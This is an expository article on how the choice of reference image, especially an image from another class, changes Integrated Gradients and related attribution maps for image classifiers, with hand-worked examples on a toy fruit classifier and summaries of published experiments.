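# Choosing a reference image from another class when explaining image classifiers with path methods

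## What a path-based explanation computes and what the reference image does

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Most classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters why a picture scored high for a class. Attribution methods partly explain a score by giving each pixel a signed number, called its attribution, for how much that pixel raised or lowered the score.

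Path-based explanations, one family of these methods, start from a second picture, called the reference image (or "baseline" in many papers). They turn it step by step into the picture under study and add up how the score responds to each pixel along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), the standard method in this family. IG's result depends on which reference image the user picks. Most users pick a black image, but some researchers have argued for starting from an image that the classifier puts in a different class.

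### The classifier as a function

Write an image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each pixel (or one for each of a pixel's three colour channels). Even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives $n = 10{,}000$ before colour. The classifier is a function that turns this list into $C$ class scores:

$$S(x) = (S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)).$$

The scores may be raw numbers, called logits, or probabilities that sum to one. Either way, the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

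An image classifier splits the space of all possible images into decision regions. The decision region of "goldfinch" is the set of all images for which "goldfinch" has the highest score. An image lies on a decision boundary when two classes tie for the highest score.

The decision regions cover every possible image, including the vast majority that look like nothing at all. A classifier with no "none of these" class has to assign even television static to one of its classes. Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, behave similarly. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave a detector an all-black image, and it still returned boxes and class scores. A reference image therefore always lies in some class's decision region or exactly on a boundary, even if the user hasn't checked which.

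### The formula

A path method explains one number at a time, so the first step is to choose a single function $f$ to follow. Usually $f$ is the score of the predicted class. With $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the reference image, IG gives pixel $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ fades from the reference into the input along a straight line. The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel alone changes. The integral is the average of this gradient over the fade. This average, called the accumulated gradient, is the part of the explanation that depends on the classifier.

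The other part, $(x_i - x'_i)$, is the difference factor. It measures how much pixel $i$ changes from the reference image to the input and contains no information about the classifier. The factor comes from the general formula for path methods, which multiplies each gradient by the speed at which pixel $i$ changes along the path. On a straight line covered in one unit of time, that speed is constant and equal to $x_i - x'_i$. Other path methods use paths that aren't straight and divide the attribution differently among the pixels.

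Why not skip the path and take the gradient at the input? Because the score has often stopped moving by then. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. This $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would say that $x$ does not matter, even though $x$ is the only thing that matters. With a reference of 0, IG picks up a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average is 1/2, the difference factor is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is exactly how much the output rose.

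This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in real classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in the online journal Distill, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) plotted the correct class's score along the path for Inception V4, an image network. The score rose steeply while the picture was still faint, then levelled off, so the gradient was small by the time the picture reached full strength.

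In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral's true value.

### Completeness

IG has a bookkeeping property called completeness. The attributions add up to the change in output between the reference and the input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

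The proof takes two steps. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at point $\alpha$ of the fade. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of every pixel's gradient times that pixel's speed:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the IG attributions. (Networks built from ReLUs have kinks where the derivative does not exist, but these are rare enough not to affect the integral.) Completeness also lets us check the computation. If the computed attributions add up to something far from $f(x) - f(x')$, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

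The proof of completeness doesn't depend on what $x'$ is. Completeness holds for a black reference, a photograph of a dog, or random static, so it can't help anyone choose among them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives a small example. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. From the reference $(0, 0)$, both variables rise together and IG gives each of them 1/2. From the reference $(1, 0)$, the first variable never moves, so its difference factor is zero and IG gives $(0, 1)$. Both attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the model and input are the same, so the change in $x_1$'s attribution from 1/2 to 0 is due only to the reference.

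The other theoretical results on IG also don't determine which reference image to choose, because they concern which method to use once a reference image has been chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount this history in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and give four sets of properties that do single out IG within a stated class of methods.

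### Black pixels on a killer whale

A black image, the usual reference, gives zero attribution to any black pixel in the input. When Sturmfels and colleagues ran IG with a black reference on a photograph of a killer whale, the map did not highlight the black parts of the animal, though the classifier may well rely on them. Those pixels are the same in the input and the reference, so the difference factor is zero, and the attribution is zero however steep the gradient.

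Changing the reference colour only changes which pixels are hidden, so a white reference hides white pixels. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) point out in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* that the attribution shrinks towards zero as a pixel's value approaches the reference value. A black reference therefore also partly hides dark grey fur.

Giving black pixels no attribution under a black reference makes sense when black means "nothing here", and Sturmfels and colleagues grant that a reference is meant to represent such absence. Their medical example shows that a zero value can instead carry information. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar and other measurements, and the reference sets every measurement to zero. A blood sugar of zero would then get zero attribution, although such a level would be fatal. Black pixels likewise carry information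 when they depict a whale.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, still uses the black image as its reference. Cui and Fan argue for this choice on the grounds that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, whose natural zero is black. I think this argument too easily assumes that a pixel value of zero provides no evidence.

 The argument takes the zero of the number scale to be the zero of evidence as well, and the whale is a counterexample.

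The choice of reference image also affects how well an explanation scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports IG's scores on DiffID, a test where higher is better, for 500 ImageNet pictures and the older network ResNet18. Changing only the reference raised the score from 0.156 with an all-zero image to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

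### The usual substitutes, and Expected Gradients

Several fixed recipes compete with black:

- A white or mid-grey image is as simple as a black one and hides its own colour in the same way.
- A blurred copy of the input removes detail while keeping the rough colours, so it favours edges and texture over smooth areas.
- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will land close to the input's by chance, and those pixels lose their attribution.

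Averaging over many references deals with the chance matches. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned this into a method called Expected Gradients, or EG. It is the average of IG over reference images drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training set:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

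EG draws a training image and a random point $\alpha$ on the line from that image to the input, evaluates the bracket, and repeats. The attribution is the average of the results. Completeness holds in a modified form, with the attributions summing to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the references. A black pixel can now get credit, because most training images have another colour there. However, EG converges more slowly. In Sturmfels and colleagues' ablation tests, which replace the top-ranked pixels and measure the drop in score, EG with training images did better than most alternatives.

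On a classifier with many classes, EG takes most of its references from other classes, even though it seems to avoid the choice of a reference. ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so about 999 in every 1,000 references drawn from it will show something from another class. EG therefore starts almost every path in another class's decision region, without selecting which class that is.

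### "No information" or "a different class"

A reference image can represent either the absence of the features or a case to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it to represent absence, so that the attributions would describe the input alone. The ideal reference would then hold no information, although Akhtar and Jalwana point out that nobody has an unambiguous definition of an absent feature in an image. A reference used for comparison is a picture of something else, which the classifier assigns to another class.

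Social science research supports the comparison reading. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) summarises research showing that people mostly explain why one thing happened rather than another. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) draws the practical conclusion that whoever wants the explanation should choose references that fit the contrast they have in mind.

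For a classifier, "Why class A?" is called a one-vs-all question, and "Why class A and not class B?" is called a one-vs-one question. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) explains the difference using a classifier that sorts apples, oranges and bananas. The classifier may recognise an apple partly by its round shape. But oranges are round too, so the reason for choosing apple over orange has to be something else, such as colour.

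Shih and colleagues argue that keeping the black reference and changing $f$ to the score difference, $S_A - S_B$, mostly fails to answer the one-vs-one question. IG is linear in $f$, so the new map is the map for A minus the map for B. If the input is clearly an apple, its orange score is probably close to zero along the whole path from black to the image, and so is the gradient of that score. The map for orange is then nearly blank, and subtracting it barely changes the explanation of "why apple?". The argument is strongest when the scores are probabilities. Raw logits need not stay near zero, so with them the rival class could visibly change the map even with a black reference.

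If the reference is instead a picture of an orange with the same outline in the same place, the background pixels agree in the two images, so their difference factor is zero and they get no attribution. The pixels inside the outline differ in colour, and their attributions add up to the whole change in the score difference, from the orange's side of the decision boundary to the apple's. The difference factor that removed the killer whale's skin from the explanation is useful here because it removes what the two fruits have in common. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea by using a healthy version of a patient's scan as the reference. Whatever the healthy and diseased scans share gets no attribution, and the signs of disease should remain.

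## A small classifier worked by hand with references from different regions

The fruit example becomes exact if the classifier is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it takes only two features of a fruit, the roundness $r$ and the redness $c$, each a number from 0 to 1. These stand in for the pixels. There are three classes, with the scores

$$\text{apple} = 4rc, \qquad \text{orange} = 4r(1-c), \qquad \text{pepper} = 4(1-r)c.$$

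The classifier gives a high apple score to round red fruit, a high orange score to round fruit that isn't red, and a high pepper score to long red fruit. The input is an ideal apple, $(r, c) = (1, 1)$, with an apple score of 4 and orange and pepper scores of 0.

Apple beats orange when $c > 1/2$, apple beats pepper when $r > 1/2$, and orange beats pepper when $r > c$. So apple's decision region is the quarter of the square where both features exceed 1/2, and the diagonal $r = c$ separates oranges from peppers in the rest. The point $(0, 0)$, which represents the black image, is at the end of that diagonal, where all three classes tie with a score of 0.

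### Four references with the same apple score

Take the apple score as the output to explain, and start from four different references:

- black, $(0, 0)$
- an orange, $(1, 0)$
- a pepper, $(0, 1)$
- a less round orange, $(0.5, 0)$

The apple score is 0 at all four references, so they all pass the near-zero-score check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. By completeness, the attributions in each explanation must sum to 4.

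The gradient of the apple score is $4c$ for roundness and $4r$ for redness. Each feature therefore affects the score in proportion to the amount of the other, which is why the starting point matters so much.

From black, both features rise together, with $r = c = \alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = (1-0)\int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = (1-0)\int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 2.$$

From the orange, roundness stays at 1 and only redness rises:

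$$\mathrm{IG}_r = (1-1)\int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = (1-0)\int_0^1 4 \, d\alpha = 4.$$

The integral for roundness is the same as it was from the black reference. Roundness had zero attribution from black only because the difference factor was zero.

The pepper is the mirror image. Redness stays at 1 and roundness rises:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = (1-0)\int_0^1 4 \, d\alpha = 4, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = (1-1)\int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.$$

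From the less round orange, $r = 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$ and $c = \alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = 0.5\int_0^1 4\alpha \, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 4(0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\, d\alpha = 3.$$

The same classifier and the same apple therefore give attributions of (2, 2), (0, 4), (4, 0) or (1, 3), depending on the reference. The apple's classification is explained by its redness when the reference is an orange and by its roundness when the reference is a pepper.

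With a black reference, IG must split the attribution evenly between $r$ and $c$, because swapping them leaves the apple score unchanged and they have equal values at both ends of the path. This symmetry argument doesn't apply when the reference is an orange, because its values of $r$ and $c$ are unequal.

The apple score is four times the product function that Sarpong and Commey use, and they regard the answers from different references as equally valid. They would call the dependence on the reference a failure only if a researcher left the reference unstated or presented one attribution as the canonical one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on models of physical systems, describes an explicit reference as a possible advantage because it makes the question clear. A forecaster could compare today's prediction with the usual weather for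 the date, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts, and these are different questions that can have different answers.

### Two oranges, two explanations

Stating the class of the reference isn't enough, though. The two oranges above have the same top class and the same apple score, and they still disagree about roundness. For any orange with no red in it, at $(r', 0)$, the integrals come to

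$$\mathrm{IG}_r = 2(1 - r'), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = 2(1 + r').$$

As $r'$ falls from 1 towards 0, the explanation moves from (0, 4) almost to (2, 2), which is the result with a black reference. The reference remains an orange throughout, so "Why an apple and not an orange?" is still an incomplete question, because the answer depends on which orange is the reference.

A different path can't remove the dependence when the reference is the orange at $(1, 0)$. Only redness has to change, so it gets all 4 points on any path where no feature reverses direction. From black, the path matters a great deal. Raising roundness first takes the path through the orange corner and gives (0, 4), while raising redness first takes it through the pepper corner and gives (4, 0). The straight line gives the average of the two.

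On real networks, other paths have made at least one test score less sensitive to the reference. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the DiffID score varied by 0.147 across three references with IG, but by only 0.032 with the paper's own path, which adds coarse detail before fine. The maps themselves may still change with the reference, because two quite different maps can score equally well.

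Averaging is another way out. The mean of the two orange explanations is (0.5, 3.5), which is what Expected Gradients would return if its references were these two oranges in equal numbers. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a newer variant of IG, credits such averaging with reducing the dependence on any single reference and with more stable results in practice. In the fruit example the dependence moves to the mix of references. With half oranges at $(1, 0)$ and half peppers at $(0, 1)$, the average is

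$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0, 4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4, 0) = (2, 2).$$

The average is exactly the explanation from black, even though none of the references is black. It doesn't show the two sharp comparisons that went into it, (0, 4) and (4, 0). The procedure in *The Explanation Game* partly avoids this by computing a separate attribution for each sampled reference before summarising them, so the user can look at the individual attributions first.

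Averaging the references themselves is a different operation. The midpoint of the orange and the pepper is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where all three classes score 1. IG from this midpoint gives $(1.5, 1.5)$. These attributions sum to 3 because the reference already has an apple score of 1.

### Changing the output

So far the output has been the apple score alone. For a one-vs-one question, the natural output is the score difference between apple and orange:

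$$D = 4rc - 4r(1-c) = 4r(2c - 1).$$

It equals 4 at the apple, $-4$ at the orange, and 0 wherever the two classes tie. Its partial derivatives are $4(2c-1)$ with respect to roundness and $8r$ with respect to redness.

From the orange at $(1, 0)$, roundness again doesn't move, and redness gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 8 \, d\alpha = 8.$$

From the boundary point $(1, 0.5)$, a round fruit halfway between the two colours, redness has half as far to go:

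$$\mathrm{IG}_c = 0.5\int_0^1 8 \, d\alpha = 4.$$

The extra 4 points from the full orange come from the first half of the path, where rising redness cancels the orange's lead. Redness builds a lead for the apple only after the path crosses the boundary. Moving the reference deeper into the orange region increases the total even though the apple hasn't changed, so part of the 8 measures how orange-like the reference was.

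From black, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = \int_0^1 4(2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 8\alpha \, d\alpha = 4.$$

The result, (0, 4), matches the one from the boundary point, but roundness gets zero for a different reason. Roundness does change along the path from black. More roundness favours the orange while the fruit is less than half red and favours the apple afterwards, and the two effects cancel.

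The table sets the two outputs side by side, with each attribution written as (roundness, redness).

| Reference | Top class at the reference | Apple score | Apple minus orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | three-way tie | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Orange (1, 0) | orange | (0, 4) | (0, 8) |
| Less round orange (0.5, 0) | orange | (1, 3) | (0, 6) |
| Pepper (0, 1) | pepper | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Boundary point (1, 0.5) | apple and orange tie | (0, 2) | (0, 4) |

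The output and the reference can be chosen independently, and changing either can change the map. With the apple score as the output and black as the reference, roundness gets an attribution of 2. That falls to 0 if we switch either the output to the score difference or the reference to the orange. Someone who changes both at once can't tell which change altered the map. So Sarpong and Commey's procedure for investigating two maps that disagree is to check first that both explain the same output, then compare the references.

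In the pepper row, the two controls don't match. The output is the apple score minus the orange score, but the path starts at a pepper. IG gives all the credit to roundness, which doesn't explain why the apple isn't an orange, since the apple and the ideal orange are equally round. Subtracting the orange score changes nothing because it stays at 0 all the way from the pepper to the apple. Shih and colleagues expect much the same in deep networks with a black reference. The small classifier doesn't have this problem with a black reference because the orange score rises to 1 halfway along the path before it falls back to 0.

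Using the score difference also removes the disagreement between the two orange references, in a sense, because both now give roundness an attribution of zero. This depends on neither orange having any red. An orange at $(0.5, 0.25)$ gives attributions of $(0.5, 4.5)$, so roundness again gets a nonzero attribution.

### A background that both images share

Now add a third feature, the brightness $b$ of the background, and let the apple score be $4rc + b$. The other two scores stay the same. The classifier might have learned the $b$ term because most of the apples in the training photographs lay on white tables.

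The input is an apple on a dark background, $(1, 1, 0)$, with an apple score of 4. The reference is an orange on a bright background, $(1, 0, 1)$, with an apple score of 1. The gradient for $b$ is 1 everywhere, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_b = (0 - 1)\int_0^1 1 \, d\alpha = -1.$$

With the apple score as the output, the explanation is 0 for roundness, 4 for redness and $-1$ for the background. These values add up to 3, the rise in the apple score from 1 to 4. The background gets a share because the classifier uses it and the two images differ there. Its share is negative relative to the reference because the orange's bright background added a point to the apple score that the apple's background does not add.

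If the orange is on the same dark background as the apple, the difference factor for $b$ becomes $0 - 0$, and the explanation becomes $(0, 4, 0)$. Brightening the apple's background would still raise the apple score by 1, but the map no longer shows this. An orange with a matching background is therefore about the worst reference for a user who suspects that a classifier relies on backgrounds. The same apple on a bright background would be better, and gives $(0, 0, -1)$.

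Roundness has also received 0 points since the first orange, because both fruits are equally round, but it still affects the points that other features get. Redness earned 4 points from the orange because both fruits were fully round. If both had a roundness of 0.75, redness would earn only 3, and roundness would still get 0. A reader of the map could not tell that roundness had affected the figure for redness.

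A black reference reduces the importance assigned to dark grey fur, and the same effect can occur outside images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies IG to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations describing simplified convection, with the system's mean state as the reference. All three variables showed little importance near the centre of the region in which the system moves. Small difference factors would produce this pattern whether or not the variables matter there.

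Shih and colleagues say the reference's background should match the input's. They sort what is in a picture into discriminating variables, such as the colour of the fruit, contingent ones, such as its size and position, and irrelevant ones, such as the background colour. They say a good reference changes only the discriminating variables. IG can't filter out changes in the other variables by itself, because it is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the input and the reference flips the sign of every attribution. The contents of the reference therefore affect the attributions as much as those of the input.

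The argument works if the background is irrelevant, which Shih and colleagues define as having no effect on the model's decision. In the classifier with $4rc + b$, the background does affect the decision. Users often want an explanation to find out whether the background matters, but a user who chooses a matched reference has already assumed that it doesn't.

There is one case in which a zero for the background is simply correct. Suppose the classifier adds $b$ to all three scores instead of only to the apple's. Brightness then never affects which class wins, and it drops out of the score difference:

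$$(4rc + b) - (4r(1-c) + b) = 4r(2c - 1).$$

Its attribution for that output is zero from every reference, including an orange on a bright background. With the original classifier, the attribution is zero only when the backgrounds match. A single map isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but we can do so by using a second reference with a different background, or by changing the input's background and recomputing the score difference.

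## Real images of another class as references

In the fruit classifier, an orange with the apple's shape and background was a point on a square, so it was easy to pick. With photographs, someone has to find or make such an image. The easiest substitute is an existing picture from the training set, which usually holds hundreds or thousands of labelled images of the other class. Such a picture is realistic, and the classifier usually assigns it with high confidence to the class the user asked about. However, it also differs from the input in pose, size, background and lighting.

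### A random image of the other class

If the input shows an apple on a kitchen table and the reference is a random photograph of an orange on its tree, nearly every pixel differs, so the difference factor is large nearly everywhere. As with the orange on a bright background, the map then partly measures the loss of things that were never in the input, here the tree's leaves.

Shih and colleagues measured the average Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) between such images on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

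| Distance from an image to | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| another image of its own class | 8.96 | 14.42 | 18.28 |
| an image of a different class | 10.32 | 14.48 | 19.06 |
| a random training image of the target class | 10.32 | 15.44 | 19.01 |
| the nearest training image of the target class | 7.18 | 5.94 | 10.54 |
| a black image | 9.28 | 26.52 | 29.04 |

On SVHN, two pictures of the same digit are about as far apart in pixel distance as two pictures of different digits, because that distance reflects colour, font and background far more than the digit itself. With a random reference, the difference factor includes all of these. On MNIST, a random digit of the target class is farther from the input than a black image is.

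The images in between cause a separate problem. Halfway along the straight line, each pixel is the average of the two pictures, so the image looks like a double exposure, with a half-transparent apple over a half-transparent tree. A path from black passes only through darker versions of the input, which at least resemble underexposed photographs. Training sets rarely contain double exposures, so training does little to control the classifier's gradients on them. These gradients matter a lot because the classifier has to switch from orange to apple somewhere between the two pictures.

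### The nearest training image

A reference closer to the input should bring in fewer irrelevant differences. The idea of using the nearest image goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used it for a Taylor expansion, an older relative of IG:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x^0_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^0), \qquad f(x^0) = 0.$$

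This method has the same difference factor as IG, but takes the gradient at a single point $x^0$ where the classifier is undecided. One way to find $x^0$ is to search along the line from the input to its closest neighbour of another class for the point where $f$ crosses zero.

One experiment on handwritten digits explained 2s using the nearest 6s by Euclidean distance as references. The upper arc and tail of the 2 got high scores, and so did the empty area where the 6 has its long left stroke, because the absence of that stroke is evidence for a 2. A blank reference would give this area no attribution. Crediting absent features is an advantage of using a reference from another class, and IG also has this advantage.

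Bach and colleagues expected the nearest neighbour to work badly as a reference for natural photographs. Real photographs are so sparse in the space of possible images that the line between two neighbours probably passes through unrealistic images, where the gradients give a poor explanation.

The distances in the table support their worry. On CIFAR10, the nearest image of the target class is still more than half as far away as a random one. A distance of 10.54 over a picture's 3,072 colour values is a root-mean-square difference of 0.19 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search also tends to favour plain, washed-out pictures, whether or not they show anything similar, because among pictures unrelated to the input, those with less contrast tend to be closer.

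Shih and colleagues saw the effects in their maps. For CIFAR10, the nearest images had little to do with the inputs and produced attributions that looked random. For house numbers, the maps put more weight on the background than maps made with a closely matched reference. For apple and orange photographs, some maps highlighted features that came from the reference image.

### Class means and medians

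The reference can also combine many images of the other class. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, tried this alongside random and nearest references. To explain why a digit is classified as a 5 rather than a 3, they used the median of 300 threes as the reference and averaged the attributions over 300 fives. The resulting map highlighted strokes at the top left that must be present in a 5, and areas at the top right and bottom left that must be empty. When they retrained networks to distinguish 5 from each of the other digits using only the significant pixels, 8 to 20% of the total, accuracy fell by at most 1.44%.

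MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the median of many threes still looks like a 3. Oranges appear in different parts of different photographs, so the average of many photographs is close to a uniform colour, as Shih and colleagues point out. Using this average as the reference has the same problems as using a plain grey image, and the classifier may not assign it to "orange".

Means and medians make more sense for data whose features have fixed meanings. Jha and colleagues' main application was splicing, in which cells cut and join RNA and may include or skip segments called exons. They merged their model's 1,357 features into 781 groups. They explained exons whose inclusion changes in the brain, and the other class was exons that all tissues always include. With the standard straight path, they found no significant groups using a zero reference and 621 using the median of the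 always-included exons.

The zero reference is unrealistic because no exon has a length of zero. To get a more realistic reference without choosing a class, Jha and colleagues fed zeros into the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds data. With this reference, the same straight path yielded 73 groups, which suggests that choosing the other class helped by more than avoiding an impossible input. They warn, though, that finding more features isn't necessarily better, and every version that yielded more than 70 to 100 groups gave similar predictive performance. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* (2022) applies their method to tumours, with a median of normal tissue samples as the reference.

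### Averaging the maps

Instead of merging the images, one can compute a map from each and average the maps. Expected Gradients does this with references from the whole training set. Shih and colleagues adapted it to one-vs-one questions by drawing references only from the target class $B$:

$$\mathrm{EG}^{B}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D_B}\left[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\right],$$

where $D_B$ is the distribution of training images in class $B$.

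A linear classifier shows what the averaging does. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, a single reference gives pixel $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of that pixel over class $B$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for its variance. The average squared difference between the input and a random reference then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)^2\right] = (x_i - \mu_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2.$$

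The variance $\sigma_i^2$ comes from details specific to individual references, such as the leaves around one orange. Averaging over $N$ independent references divides the typical effect of these details on the map by $\sqrt{N}$, or about 14 for 200 references.

The term $(x_i - \mu_i)^2$ remains however many references we add. The attribution converges to $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is what IG would give from the class mean. In the fruit classifier, averaging the maps and averaging the references gave different answers because its scores weren't linear. For photographs, $\mu_i$ is a dull average colour almost everywhere, so averaging removes the tree in the orange's background, but the table in the apple's background still stands out. In a deep network, each map is also still computed from double exposures, and averaging can't correct an error that all the maps share.

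*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports this sort of leftover for ordinary Expected Gradients, which often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Shih and colleagues also found that the class-restricted maps were noisy, with highlights in the background of the apple and orange photographs.

Real reference images from another class had mixed scores on the small networks of the time. One ablation test inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixels and measured how fast the score difference fell, with higher values being better. On SVHN, class-restricted EG scored 0.878, the nearest image 0.861 and a black image 0.346. On a test of whether attributions match the effect of changing one pixel at a time, EG did much better than the nearest image, scoring 0.548 against 0.265.

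EG did worse than the nearest image at keeping attribution on the digit. House numbers rarely reach the left and right edges of an SVHN picture, so Shih and colleagues divided the average attribution at those edges by the average in the centre. The ratio was 0.128 for the nearest image, 0.217 for EG and 0.268 for black. On BAM, a dataset of objects pasted onto scenes, EG and the nearest image scored almost the same.

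### Contrastive Integrated Gradients on pathology slides

In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case for references from another class. They explain cancer-diagnosis classifiers that label whole-slide images, which are very high-resolution scans of tissue. Software cuts each scan into patches, and ResNet-50, an older image network, turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. A second network pools the features of all the patches and predicts a label for the slide. The method attributes the prediction to these features rather than to pixels. To map the attributions back onto the slide, Vu and colleagues average their absolute values within each patch.

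For a slide with a tumour, the reference consists of patches from slides without one. Vu and colleagues reject three alternatives:

- A vector of zeros may lie far from any real patch, and zero may have an unintended meaning among the learned features.
- The mean of the dataset leans towards whichever class is most common.
- Randomly drawn patches may come from the input's own class, which weakens the contrast.

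Working with features changes the double-exposure problem but does not remove it. Patches on two different slides have no matching positions, so there is no pose to align, but a blend of two feature lists may still not correspond to any real tissue.

The method, CIG for short, also replaces the output that IG follows. Let $F(x)$ be the list of all the classifier's logits. CIG follows the squared distance between the current logits and those of the reference:

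$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \left\| F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - F(x') \right\|^2}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions sum to $\|F(x) - F(x')\|^2$. In the fruit classifier, the path from the ideal orange to the apple gives redness an attribution of 32 and roundness still 0, because the difference factor hasn't changed.

With a single logit $f$, the derivative inside the integral is

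$$2\big(f - f(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

CIG therefore weights each gradient by how far the logit has already moved from its value at the reference, so gradients close to the reference contribute almost nothing. If $f$ is linear, this multiplies every IG attribution by the same number, so their ranking by absolute value stays the same, but with deep networks it can change. Squaring also discards direction, so the total is the same whether the logits moved towards "tumour" or away from it.

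The experiments cover breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes (the CAMELYON16 dataset), three subtypes of kidney cancer and two of lung cancer. For the subtypes, the opposite class is another cancer rather than healthy tissue. Vu and colleagues drew each reference from patches pooled from 30 slides of the opposite class.

Their main score, MIL-AIC, comes from a test that also starts with opposite-class patches. The test swaps in the patches of the slide under study, highest-ranked first, and records how soon the classifier predicts the correct label. A second score, MIL-SIC, measures the probability of the correct label instead and gives similar results. The table lists MIL-AIC for CLAM, an attention-based classifier. Higher scores are better.

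| Slides | Random ranking | Plain gradient | IG | CIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.356 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Kidney, clear cell | 0.276 | 0.730 | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Kidney, papillary | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| Kidney, chromophobe | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.209 |
| Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.312 |
| Lung, squamous cell | 0.200 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |

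CIG beats IG in every row, though the scores vary widely between slides. On the lymph nodes, the standard deviations are 0.166 for CIG and 0.261 for IG. With a simpler classifier, the lead there shrinks to 0.965 against 0.962, while on squamous lung cancer it is 0.759 against 0.672. (The paper's text credits the 0.759 to CLAM, but its table lists it under the simpler classifier.)

The experiments don't show how much of this is due to the reference. IG and CIG both start from the same opposite-class pool, so the gap between them measures the effect of changing the formula. Vu and colleagues write that opposite-class references help standard IG too, but these experiments include no runs of IG or CIG from zeros, the mean or same-class patches.

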